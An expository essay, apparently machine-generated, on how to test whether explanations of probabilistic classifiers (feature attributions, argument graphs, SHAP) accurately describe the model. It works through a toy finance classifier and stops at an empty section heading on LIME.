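# Descriptive accuracy of explanations for probabilistic classifiers, and whether argumentation can deliver it

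## What it means for an explanation to describe a classifier

An explanation of a machine learning model's output gives a person reasons for that output. Its descriptive accuracy is the degree to which those reasons match how the model works. Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, imagine a patient whom an AI system rates as at high risk of disease X. One reason given is that a value Y in the patient's blood test is high. The patient believes the explanation and tries to lower Y, for instance by changing their lifestyle, but the system would have predicted the same high risk with a low Y.

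Y really is high, but the explanation falsely suggests that this made a difference to the prediction. If the patient finds this out, they will trust the system less, even if the diagnosis was right. If they never find out, they will go on trusting a system that misleads its users, which Albini and colleagues count as a failure of fairness. A bad explanation method can deceive everybody who uses it, whereas a biased model treats some groups badly.

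### A classifier small enough to check

A *probabilistic classifier* takes an input x, made up of feature values, and computes P(C = ω | x), the probability of each value ω that a class variable C can take. Its answer is the value with the highest probability. A classifier with several class variables gives an answer for each.

A *local explanation* covers only one such answer for one input, the *explained input*. The most common kind is a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to the output. A positive number means that the feature's current value counts towards the answer, a negative number means that it counts against the answer, and zero means that the feature is irrelevant. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, work on any classifier because they treat it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

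Albini and colleagues use a toy classifier from finance that is small enough to check by hand. Its four features, each either + or −, are the company's share price trend (s), devaluation of the currency (d), a healthy housing market (h) and a negative breaking news cycle (n). Its class variables are a drop in consumer confidence (c) and a problematic external event (e). The original table gives the probability of the predicted value, which is sometimes + and sometimes −, so neighbouring numbers are hard to compare. Here is the same table with the probability of + throughout.

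| d | h | n | P(c = +) | Winning value of c | P(e = +) if s is + | P(e = +) if s is − |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | .60 | + | .60 | 1 |
| + | + | − | .35 | − | 0 | .35 |
| + | − | + | 1 | + | .60 | 1 |
| + | − | − | .60 | + | .60 | 1 |
| − | + | + | .60 | + | .60 | 1 |
| − | + | − | 0 | − | 0 | .35 |
| − | − | + | 1 | + | .60 | 1 |
| − | − | − | .35 | − | 0 | .35 |

Eight rows cover all sixteen inputs, because s makes no difference to c.

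A chain of two smaller classifiers produces exactly the same numbers. The first takes d, h and n and computes c, as in the left half of the table. The second takes s and the winning value of c, and computes e:

| s | c | P(e = +) |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | .60 |
| + | − | 0 |
| − | + | 1 |
| − | − | .35 |

Only the most probable value of c passes down the chain, so P(e = +) is the same in the first and third rows of the large table, even though P(c = +) is .60 in the first and 1 in the third. The chain has five direct dependencies, from d, h and n to c and from s and c to e. A list of these dependencies is the classifier's *structural description*, and it can be drawn as a directed graph.

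When all four features are +, the classifier predicts c = + and e = +, each with probability .60. Changing only d (currency devaluation) to − gives the fifth row, where both probabilities are still .60, so for this input d is in the same position as the patient's Y. But whether d is a reason depends on the input being explained. When h and n are both −, changing d from + to − lowers P(c = +) from .60 to .35 and reverses the prediction.

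### Describing and persuading

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy restricts explanations to a simple form, such as a decision tree of limited depth, and selects the one that agrees best with the underlying model. A persuasive strategy gives up some of this agreement to fit the explanation to the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts ordinary simplification as persuasive, for example when a researcher fits a tree of depth 40 and cuts off everything below depth 10 because the full tree would be too hard to follow.

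People tend to trust and understand explanations that match what they already expect. She worries that if researchers score explanations by asking people, they will at some point favor explanations that match a user's mistaken picture of the model over ones that match the model itself, and that later work will copy the methods that scored well. One of her remedies is to produce the fully descriptive explanation first, and only then alter it for the reader.

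Herman's "descriptive" still means agreement between outputs. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives a broader definition, in which descriptive accuracy is how far an interpretation method "objectively captures the relationships" that the model has learned. The paper also requires predictive accuracy, which is how well the model itself fits the data, and relevancy, which is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want a different but consistent account of the same model.

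So an error can enter between the world and the model or between the model and the explanation. The model may have diagnosed the patient correctly while the explanation misstated the model's reason. An explanation can also accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer, which is what someone repairing the model needs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that nobody should grade an explanation against human-provided correct answers, because those bring in beliefs about what the model *should* do.

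Papers use these terms differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Albini and colleagues define predictive accuracy as a property of the predictions that the *explanation* yields, which makes it similar to fidelity. Murdoch and colleagues clearly mean the model's fit. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, a paper in medical statistics, uses the term as Murdoch and colleagues do: the statistical model should capture how treatment effects really differ between patients, and the interpretation should then reflect the differences that the model found. "Faithfulness" is used even less consistently. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which is nearly descriptive accuracy, while Albini and colleagues group it with fidelity.

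### Why matching the outputs is not enough

Fidelity applies when the explanation is a small model that can make predictions. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines the fidelity of an explanation E to a black box B as 1 − L(E, B), where L is the average loss between the two models' outputs over the data. With the simplest loss, 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, fidelity is the share of inputs on which E and B agree.

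They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still conceal what is wrong with the model. If the features a user accepts carry enough information to reconstruct a feature the user would object to, an explanation can use the accepted features to imitate a model that uses the objectionable one. Their main example is a classifier for bail decisions whose rules refer to race and gender. The explanation they built for it mentions neither, and instead uses features such as prior jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. Law and criminal justice experts were far more willing to trust the classifier after reading this explanation.

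Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the opposite error. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and don't use race explicitly. Both features correlate with race, so an explanation model could predict their outputs fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. That rule would summarise the predictions but misstate how the models compute them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Because COMPAS is proprietary, she can't show what it computes, and she claims only that it may well not use race beyond those correlations. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

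The toy classifier illustrates the same point without assumptions about what a hidden model might contain. The rule "e is + if n is +, or if d is + and h is −, and otherwise e is −" matches the classifier's answer for e on all sixteen inputs, so its fidelity is perfect. But the chain computes e from s and c, and the rule contains neither. A stricter loss that compared probabilities instead of answers would reveal that s is missing, because changing s from + to − at the all-plus input raises P(e = +) from .60 to 1. It would not reveal that c is missing, because d, h and n determine c, so a rule can always imitate the outputs without it.

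Rudin comes close to concluding that only the model itself can accurately explain the model. An explanation completely faithful to the original's computation would equal the original, she argues, so one might as well build a model that people can read. She finds that on structured data with meaningful features, such models usually perform about as well. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, since an explanation approximates the model and must go wrong on some inputs, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. They don't accept readable models on trust either, because researchers had taken attention weights (the numbers by which some neural networks weight parts of a text) to be inherently interpretable, and later work cast doubt on that.

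The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against an explanation that stands in for a whole model. A local explanation can be much more limited. For example, the claim that n counts towards c = + when all four features are + is about only one input, and it can be true even though it leaves out a lot about the model.

### Why convincing the reader is not enough

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome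 in that case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about doctors who accept a clinical decision system's explanation without checking it, and argues that research on large language models puts too much weight on how plausible the models' explanations are.

An explanation can persuade people, and even improve their decisions, without telling them anything about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users will find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they will tend to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

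They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. This argument only covers asking people how good an explanation looks. Anybody can still check a specific claim against the model using the sixteen inputs above, and a program can check it on many more.

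Plausibility and accuracy need not conflict. Herman treats them as a trade-off, but *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared explanation methods on several language tasks and concluded that a method could probably do well on both. Its evidence is somewhat indirect, because it measured plausibility against explanations that GPT-4 wrote in the role of an expert.

### Reasons for and against as an argument graph

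Argumentation theory studies how the reasons people give for and against a claim support or defeat it. Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument has three basic parts. The *claim* is the conclusion. The *data* are the facts offered to support it. The *warrant* is what justifies the step from the data to the claim, and people often leave it unstated.

Albini and colleagues apply Toulmin's model of argument to descriptive accuracy. In the patient's case, the claim is that the risk of disease X is high, and the datum is that Y is high. The patient has to supply the warrant, and will probably think of a medical one, such as that people with a high Y tend to get X. That may be true, but an explanation of the *classifier* needs a different warrant, namely that in this system a high Y makes the prediction of high risk more probable. The system does not state this warrant, but the explanation is accurate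 if the warrant correctly describes the system's behaviour.

A second strand of the theory ignores the inner structure of arguments and considers only the relations between them. In the abstract argumentation that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, the only relation is attack. Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex added support in 2005, which gives a *bipolar argumentation framework*. This is a triple (Args, Att, Supp), where Args is a set of arguments and Att and Supp are sets of ordered pairs of arguments. It can be drawn as a graph with two kinds of arrow. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys the many ways of evaluating such graphs. Some pick out sets of arguments that can be accepted together, and others compute a numerical strength for each argument. In a *quantitative* bipolar framework, every argument also starts with a base score. Attackers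 lower its strength from that score and supporters raise it.

Feature attributions fit this format easily. Each feature, with its current value, becomes an argument, and so does the classifier's answer. A feature with a positive attribution supports the answer, and one with a negative attribution attacks it. Čyras and colleagues remark that attribution methods can count as argumentative because they already link inputs to outputs through weighted positive and negative relations.

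However, the translation works for any list of signed numbers, even a made-up one, so a tidy graph is no evidence of accuracy. A reader told that one argument supports another will expect the second to be weaker without the first, and a reader told that it attacks the other will expect the second to be stronger without it. The graph is therefore accurate only if a supporting value makes the value it supports more probable than it would otherwise be, and an attacking value makes the value it attacks less probable.

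At the all-plus input, changing n to − lowers P(c = +) from .60 to .35, so negative news supports a drop in consumer confidence. Changing h to − raises the same probability from .60 to 1, so a healthy housing market attacks c = +. A support or attack arrow from d to c would be false. Albini and colleagues formalize this requirement on direction as a test, and add a weaker test of relevance and a separate test of structure.

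The graph can also show an argument as both a conclusion and a reason, which a flat list of features can't. In the chain, for example, c depends on d, h and n and in turn affects e. Outputs alone can't settle whether n affects e directly or through c. Changing n to − at the all-plus input lowers P(e = +) from .60 to 0, so a support arrow drawn straight from n to e has the right direction, even though n acts only through c in the chain.

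People disagree about whether that matters. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many evaluations of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. In 2017, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues similarly required attributions to be identical for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. Albini and colleagues call this requirement partly questionable, because someone debugging a model may want to see precisely such internal differences. In their view, the arrow from n to e is acceptable for a classifier that looks up its answers in the large table but wrong for the chain, even though the two return the same probabilities for all sixteen inputs.

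## Choosing a test: relevance, direction and structure

An arrow like the one from n to e can mean either that changing n changes the probability of e = +, or that the classifier computes e directly from n. Evaluators have to settle what an explanation means before checking whether it is accurate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that common formats leave this open. A list of important words can mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. A reader can take a feature attribution as a forecast of how the output changes when a feature changes, as a ranking of features, or only as a way to pick the top few.

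Albini and colleagues sort explanations into four forms, based on whether an explanation lists features or relations between pairs of variables, and whether it gives them signs. The examples below are for the all-plus input.

| Form | What it lists | Example | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | A set of features F | {h, n} for c | h and n matter to c = + |
| Bipolar | Positive features F₊ and negative features F₋ | n positive, h negative, for c | n makes c = + more probable, h makes it less probable |
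| Relational unipolar | A set R of ordered pairs of variables | (s, e) and (c, e) | s and c each matter to e = + |
| Relational bipolar | Positive pairs R₊ and negative pairs R₋ | (c, e) positive, (s, e) negative | c makes e = + more probable, s makes it less probable |

The output of LIME or SHAP becomes a bipolar explanation if one keeps the signs of the attributions and discards their sizes. Features with an attribution of zero are left out, so the claim that they are irrelevant is not tested.

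*Contrastive explanations* are easy to restate wrongly. They list "pertinent positives", features whose presence matters to the result, and "pertinent negatives", features whose absence matters. Both count in favour of the result, although the names suggest reasons for and against it. Anyone who treats the pertinent negatives as reasons against the result when applying a test will therefore fail an explanation that may be accurate.

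### The three tests

Let x be the input being explained, and let ω be the value that the classifier assigns to the class variable C given x. For a feature X, let x′ be any input that differs from x only in the value of X.

The *naive* test is about relevance. An explanation with feature set F passes if

for every X in F, there is some x′ such that P(C = ω | x′) ≠ P(C = ω | x).

So each cited feature needs at least one other value that would change the probability. At the all-plus input, {h, n} passes as an explanation of c = +, because changing either feature changes the probability. The set {s, d, h, n} fails, because the probability stays at .60 when s or d changes.

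The *dialectical* test is about direction. An explanation with positive features F₊ and negative features F₋ passes if

for every X in F₊ and every x′, P(C = ω | x) > P(C = ω | x′), and

for every X in F₋ and every x′, P(C = ω | x) < P(C = ω | x′).

A positive feature's current value must make the answer more probable than any other value of that feature would, and a negative feature's current value must make it less probable. The explanation of c = + passes this test with n as positive and h as negative, but fails with both as positive, even though both features are relevant. The passing explanation also fails if d is added as a positive feature.

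Any explanation that passes the dialectical test also passes the naive one, provided every feature has at least two possible values. To prove this, take any cited feature X and any x′ that gives it a different value. Because the explanation passes the dialectical test, P(C = ω | x) is either greater or smaller than P(C = ω | x′). The two therefore differ, which is all the naive test requires of X. The converse is false, because the explanation with h and n both positive passes the naive test but fails the dialectical one.

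For relations, the tests apply to each pair (V, W) separately, and V can be a feature or a class variable. Albini and colleagues write set(V = v′) for giving V another value. If V is a feature, this means changing the input. If V is a class variable, it means conditioning on the new value, so the relevant probability is P(W = w | x, V = v′), where w is W's value for x. The naive test again requires at least one v′ that changes the probability of W = w, and the dialectical test requires every v′ to change it in the direction the sign implies.

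The *structural* test requires every pair in the explanation to appear in the classifier's structural description SD, that is, R ⊆ SD, or R₊ ∪ R₋ ⊆ SD if the pairs have signs. The test uses no probabilities.

Here are nine possible arrows at the all-plus input. The probability of the second variable being + starts at .60 in every row.

| Arrow | Probability after changing the first variable to − | Passes the naive test | Sign that passes the dialectical test | Passes the structural test for the chain |
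|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → c | .60 | no | none | no |
| d → c | .60 | no | none | yes |
| h → c | 1 | yes | negative | yes |
| n → c | .35 | yes | positive | yes |
| s → e | 1 | yes | negative | yes |
| c → e | 0 | yes | positive | yes |
| d → e | .60 | no | none | no |
| h → e | .60 | no | none | no |
| n → e | 0 | yes | positive | no |

An explanation of e = + with support from c and attack from s passes all three tests. If n replaces c, the explanation still passes the naive and dialectical tests but fails the structural one. The arrow from d to c passes the structural test because c directly depends on d in the chain, but it fails the other two because d makes no difference at this input. So passing either the structural or the naive test doesn't imply passing the other.

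### What the tests can't detect

All three tests check only what an explanation cites, so an empty explanation passes every one of them. Completeness needs a separate check.

In the toy classifier every feature has two values, so "some other value" and "every other value" mean the same thing, but they differ when a feature has more values. Suppose a patient's blood value Y can be low, normal, high or very high, and the predicted risk of disease X is .2, .4, .6 or .8 respectively. If the patient's Y is high, it passes the naive test. But it fails the dialectical test as a positive reason, because a very high Y would raise the risk further, and as a negative reason, because a normal Y would lower it. The same happens to the middle values of any feature whose effect rises steadily. Yet a patient who hears that a high Y counts towards the diagnosis is presumably comparing it with a normal Y,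 and the explanation is true for that comparison.

The naive test has the opposite weakness. It counts a feature with a hundred possible values as relevant even if only one of them, perhaps a rare one, slightly changes the probability.

One option is to choose the comparison to suit the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues do this for the notices in which US creditors must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. One method accepted in the regulator's official interpretation is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. Shanklin and colleagues argue for this kind of reference, close to the boundary between approval and denial, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. A clinic could similarly compare a high Y only with a normal one. That test would be weaker than the dialectical one, but closer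 to what the patient takes the explanation to mean.

The tests also don't account for the size of a change in probability, so a drop from .60 to .599 counts as much as a drop from .60 to 0. An explanation can pass even if the classifier's answer stays the same, which is why Albini and colleagues consider the naive test too weak for counterfactual explanations. Those tell people what change would have reversed the result, ideally one they could make.

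Changing features one at a time hides joint effects. When every input feature is +, d looks irrelevant to c, but once n is changed to −, changing d as well lowers P(c = +) from .35 to 0.

Testing arrows one at a time creates a related problem, because two arrows can each pass all three tests and together suggest a false conclusion. For example, a healthy housing market attacks c, c supports e, and both arrows pass. Changing h leaves P(e = +) at .60, because it only makes c = + more certain and the chain passes on just the winning value. But a reader may well conclude from the two arrows that a healthy housing market counts against e.

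Finally, there is the use of conditioning for class variables. In the chain this is harmless, because c is an ordinary input of the second classifier. In a Bayesian network, a probability model whose arrows mark direct dependencies between variables, it can produce the wrong sign. Suppose a network has a third class variable, a, which affects both c and e. For the explained input, a is + with probability .6. If a is +, then c is + with probability .9, and if a is −, with probability .1. The probabilities for e are:

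| a | c | P(e = +) |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | .70 |
| + | − | .90 |
| − | + | .20 |
| − | − | .40 |

Whatever the value of a, the probability of e = + is .20 lower when c = + than when c = −, so c should attack e. But c = − is also evidence that a is −, which makes e = + less probable, and P(e = +) falls from about .58 overall to about .47 given c = −. A *support* arrow from c to e therefore passes the dialectical test, and also the structural test, since e depends directly on c. Forcing c to − without affecting a would instead raise P(e = +) to .70. Albini and colleagues say in their verbal description of the test that the other variables that matter to e keep their values, but their formula doesn't ensure this when one of those variables is an uncertain class variable like a.

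### Comparison with sensitivity axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, laid down axioms for attribution methods instead, because they could think of no empirical evaluation that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from artifacts of changing the data. For example, a network's score may drop when someone alters part of an image only because the network never saw such an image in training. The same worry applies to the naive and dialectical tests, which can create combinations of feature values that never occur.

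The axioms compare the explained input with a *baseline*, a neutral input such as an all-black image. Sensitivity has two parts:

- (a) If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.
- (b) If the network's function doesn't depend on a variable at all, that variable must get zero.

Part (b) is weaker than the naive test. An explanation violates (b) only if it cites a feature that can be changed at any input without effect. Changing that feature has no effect at x either, so the explanation also fails the naive test. But d affects c at some inputs, so (b) allows d a non-zero attribution at the all-plus input, even though that attribution fails the naive test.

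Part (a) works in the opposite direction, because it specifies what an explanation must include. Suppose the baseline differs from the all-plus input only in h. P(c = +) is then 1 at the baseline and .60 at the input, so an attribution of zero for h violates the axiom. An explanation that leaves h out can still pass every test in the previous subsections. Albini and colleagues recognise this difference and leave resolving it to future work.

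Part (a) also shows that the size of the change matters. A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x is relevant, but the gradient at 2 is zero, which suggests that x is irrelevant.

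Two methods can use the same baseline and still give different explanations. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). *Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and assigns the whole increase to x₁. The Shapley method, which underlies SHAP, averages each feature's effect over all orders of switching the features from baseline to input, and assigns half the increase to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. If 0 is the only alternative value for each feature, both explanations pass the naive and dialectical tests.

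### Comparison with infidelity

Infidelity, unlike these tests, does grade the sizes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a model f and an attribution φ as

INFD = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here I is a random perturbation, which the evaluator subtracts from the input. The sum is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that occurs. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so a lower score is better.

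We apply this to c = + at the all-plus input, coding + as 1 and − as 0. Each perturbation switches one of the four features, chosen with equal probability, to −. The actual drops are 0 for s, 0 for d, −.40 for h and .25 for n.

| Attribution to s, d, h, n | Infidelity | Naive and dialectical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −.40, .25 | 0 | passes both |
| 0, .04, −.40, .25 | .0004 | fails both |
| 0, 0, −.01, .01 | .052 | passes both |

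The second attribution contains a false reason but has an almost perfect infidelity score. The third has only true reasons but gets their sizes badly wrong, and its infidelity is over a hundred times higher. Which is worse depends on how readers will use it. The third is better for someone who wants to know whether devaluation counted against the company, and the second is better for someone estimating how much the probability would move.

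The choice of perturbation matters even more. If the evaluator always switches all four features at once, P(c = +) falls from .60 to .35. Any attribution whose numbers add up to .25 then has an infidelity of zero, even one that gives the whole .25 to s, which never affects c. Yeh and colleagues prove in general that, with a single fixed baseline, minimising infidelity only requires the contributions to add up to the difference in output.

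They also show that different perturbations make different existing methods optimal. Tiny changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient, setting single features to zero favours occlusion, and a particular weighting of groups of features favours Shapley values. They present this as a strength because one measure unifies many methods, but it also means that the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best.

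Albini and colleagues correctly object that infidelity treats the classifier as a black box and so can't guarantee descriptive accuracy. But their own naive and dialectical tests also use just the output probabilities when they deal with features. Only the structural test requires knowledge of how the classifier is built.

### When the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which three published metrics favour three different explanations. Besides infidelity, they use two metrics that depend only on an explanation's top-ranked features. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's score when only those features remain, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better. The model has four binary features. Its score is 20 when all four are 1, and setting each one to 0 on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively.

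| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions ranks first on one metric. All three pass the naive and dialectical tests, because every feature is a positive reason and appears as one in all three. The tests avoid the disagreement between metrics only because they don't measure the sizes and rankings on which the metrics differ.

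This problem also occurs outside constructed cases. Albini and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Chan and colleagues of six metrics for language tasks, in which the most faithful method on one metric could be the least faithful on another.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is one requirement that people can specify in different ways. An evaluator has to choose what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. In these terms, the dialectical test treats the claim as a positive or negative sign, compares the input with every variant that differs in one feature, and fails the explanation if any comparison contradicts the sign. The structural test falls outside their scheme, which covers only evaluations that compare a fixed model's outputs.

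Their main case shows how a choice of comparisons can leave out a reason the applicant needs. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in a credit notice. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's default-risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the history and the usage, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the usage figure would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the usage figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

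Single-feature changes handle that case better, but they fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor passes the naive test. Shanklin and colleagues therefore stop short of recommending single changes as the rule for credit notices.

### Randomising the model

The tests so far examine one explanation at a time. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whole methods for producing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network's prediction. The tests destroyed what a model had learned and checked whether its explanations changed.

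In one check they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working down layer by layer. In another they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. A method that explains what the original network learned should give a different map in both cases. Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network they had randomised. Its maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

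The results for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included signs, which matters when choosing between signed and unsigned claims. After several rounds of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value was still similar to the original. With signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Somebody who looked only at which pixels mattered could have missed this change.

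Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy, because reversing all the signs of a method that passes would not change how strongly it responds to randomisation. Failing is stronger evidence of inaccuracy, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the data. On images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, both ordinary and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So guided backpropagation may have failed the original checks partly because of the images.

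### Two classifiers with the same outputs

Sundararajan and colleagues' second axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires attributions to be identical for any two networks whose outputs are equal for every input. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the input features, and that this definition doesn't refer to implementation. They also point out that training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, depending on where it starts. It would be odd for the explanation to depend on the starting point.

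Two small networks illustrate the problem. Write r(z) for max(z, 0), and let

f(x₁, x₂) = r(r(x₁) − 1 − r(x₂)) and g(x₁, x₂) = r(r(x₁ − 1) − r(x₂)).

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there both networks return 0, so f and g always have the same output. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1. But DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit back through a network layer by layer, give different attributions for f and g.

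*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that, without it, attributions might carry information about a model's architecture. But someone debugging a model may want that information. Albini and colleagues add that two models are unlikely to be exactly equivalent in practice, and that a test of relevance should deal with any difference in their use of irrelevant features.

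Satisfying the axiom proves little. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) notes that black-box methods satisfy it automatically, because they don't access the implementation. A method that returned the same invented list for every model would also satisfy it, but would fail the randomisation checks. Those checks don't conflict with the axiom, because randomising a network normally changes its outputs as well as its weights.

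Invariance is also hard to measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a study that compared feature importances across models trained from different random starting points. Such models may compute different functions, so differences between their explanations may correctly reflect differences between the models.

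Separating claims about features from claims about relations resolves much of the dispute. The naive and dialectical tests for features depend only on the classifier's output probabilities, so an explanation must get the same verdict for any two classifiers with the same probabilities. For example, "n for, h against" passes for both the large table and the chain. It is reasonable to require this invariance when an explanation only assigns credit to features.

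It is not reasonable for an explanation that shows intermediate steps. The arrow from c to e describes something that happens in the chain but not in the table. The table lists probabilities for c and for e but not how the two vary together. It therefore gives no value for P(e = + | x, c = −), and the dialectical test can't be run on that arrow.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that a method can use relations between variables and still be invariant. Its method computes attributions along a causal graph, and the paper proves that the method is invariant if the graph and its mechanisms stay fixed while only the model varies. The paper argues that the axiom was always meant to compare two models under one shared explanation setup. The graph can stay fixed because it isn't part of the model. The toy classifier's structural description is part of the model, so replacing the chain with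 the table changes the graph too.

Requiring equal outputs on *all* inputs is also stricter than requiring them on all the data. Suppose two features have the same value for every past applicant, and one credit model uses the first while another uses the second. The models agree on every real case, but changing one feature without the other shows which feature each model uses. A US creditor would need to know this about its model, because the official interpretation requires the stated reasons to describe factors "actually considered or scored".

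## Testing LIME and SHAP explanations

LIME and SHAP both explain an output by comparing it with the classifier's outputs for other inputs. They differ in which inputs they compare and how they turn the comparison into one weight per feature. The toy classifier has only sixteen possible inputs, so a reader can compute both sets of weights exactly and see why some fail the tests.

### SHAP by hand

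The Shapley values on which SHAP rests come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the average output over the inputs that have the same values as the explained input for every feature in S. Game theorists call v the *characteristic function*. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use the simplest version, in which all those inputs count equally. With m features, the weight of feature i is

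Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, fix the features one at a time, note how far the average moves when i's turn comes, and take the mean of that movement over all possible orders.

For e = + at the all-plus input, v has these values:

| Features fixed at +, apart from s | Mean P(e = +), s varying | Mean P(e = +), s fixed at + |
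|---|---|---|
| none | .566 | .375 |
| d | .644 | .450 |
| h | .488 | .300 |
| d and h | .488 | .300 |
| n, with or without d and h | .800 | .600 |

Currency devaluation (d) comes first in 6 of the 24 orders and raises the average from .566 to .644. In another 2 it comes second, after s, and raises the average from .375 to .450. In the other 16, h or n comes before it, and once either is +, d has no effect on the winning value of c. The weight of d is therefore (6 × .078 + 2 × .075)/24, or about .026. The same procedure gives the other weights.

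| Feature | SHAP weight | P(e = +) after changing only this feature | Naive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | −.195 | 1 | passes |
| d | .026 | .60 | fails |
| h | −.051 | .60 | fails |
| n | .255 | 0 | passes |

The weights add up to .034, the difference between the explained probability, .60, and the overall mean, .566. This property is called *local accuracy*, and SHAP is the only method with additive weights that has both it and two other properties. Albini and colleagues point out that none of the three concerns the model's inner workings.

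They report the same weights to two decimals and use d to prove that SHAP can fail the naive test. (Their text gives the probability after the change as 1, but their table gives .60.) They don't mention that h fails too. So d and h, two of the four reasons, are irrelevant at this input, which means they also fail the dialectical test. Three of the four fail the structural test for the chain, where only s feeds directly into e.

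The result also depends on the *background*, the collection of inputs over which SHAP averages. One can compute v(S) by taking each background input, overwriting the features in S with their values in the explained input, and averaging the outputs. Overwriting d changes the output only for the two inputs in which d, h and n are all −. If an analyst keeps the same classifier but omits from the background the four inputs in which h and n are both −, d and h each get a weight of exactly zero, and the explanation passes the naive and dialectical tests.

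### LIME by hand

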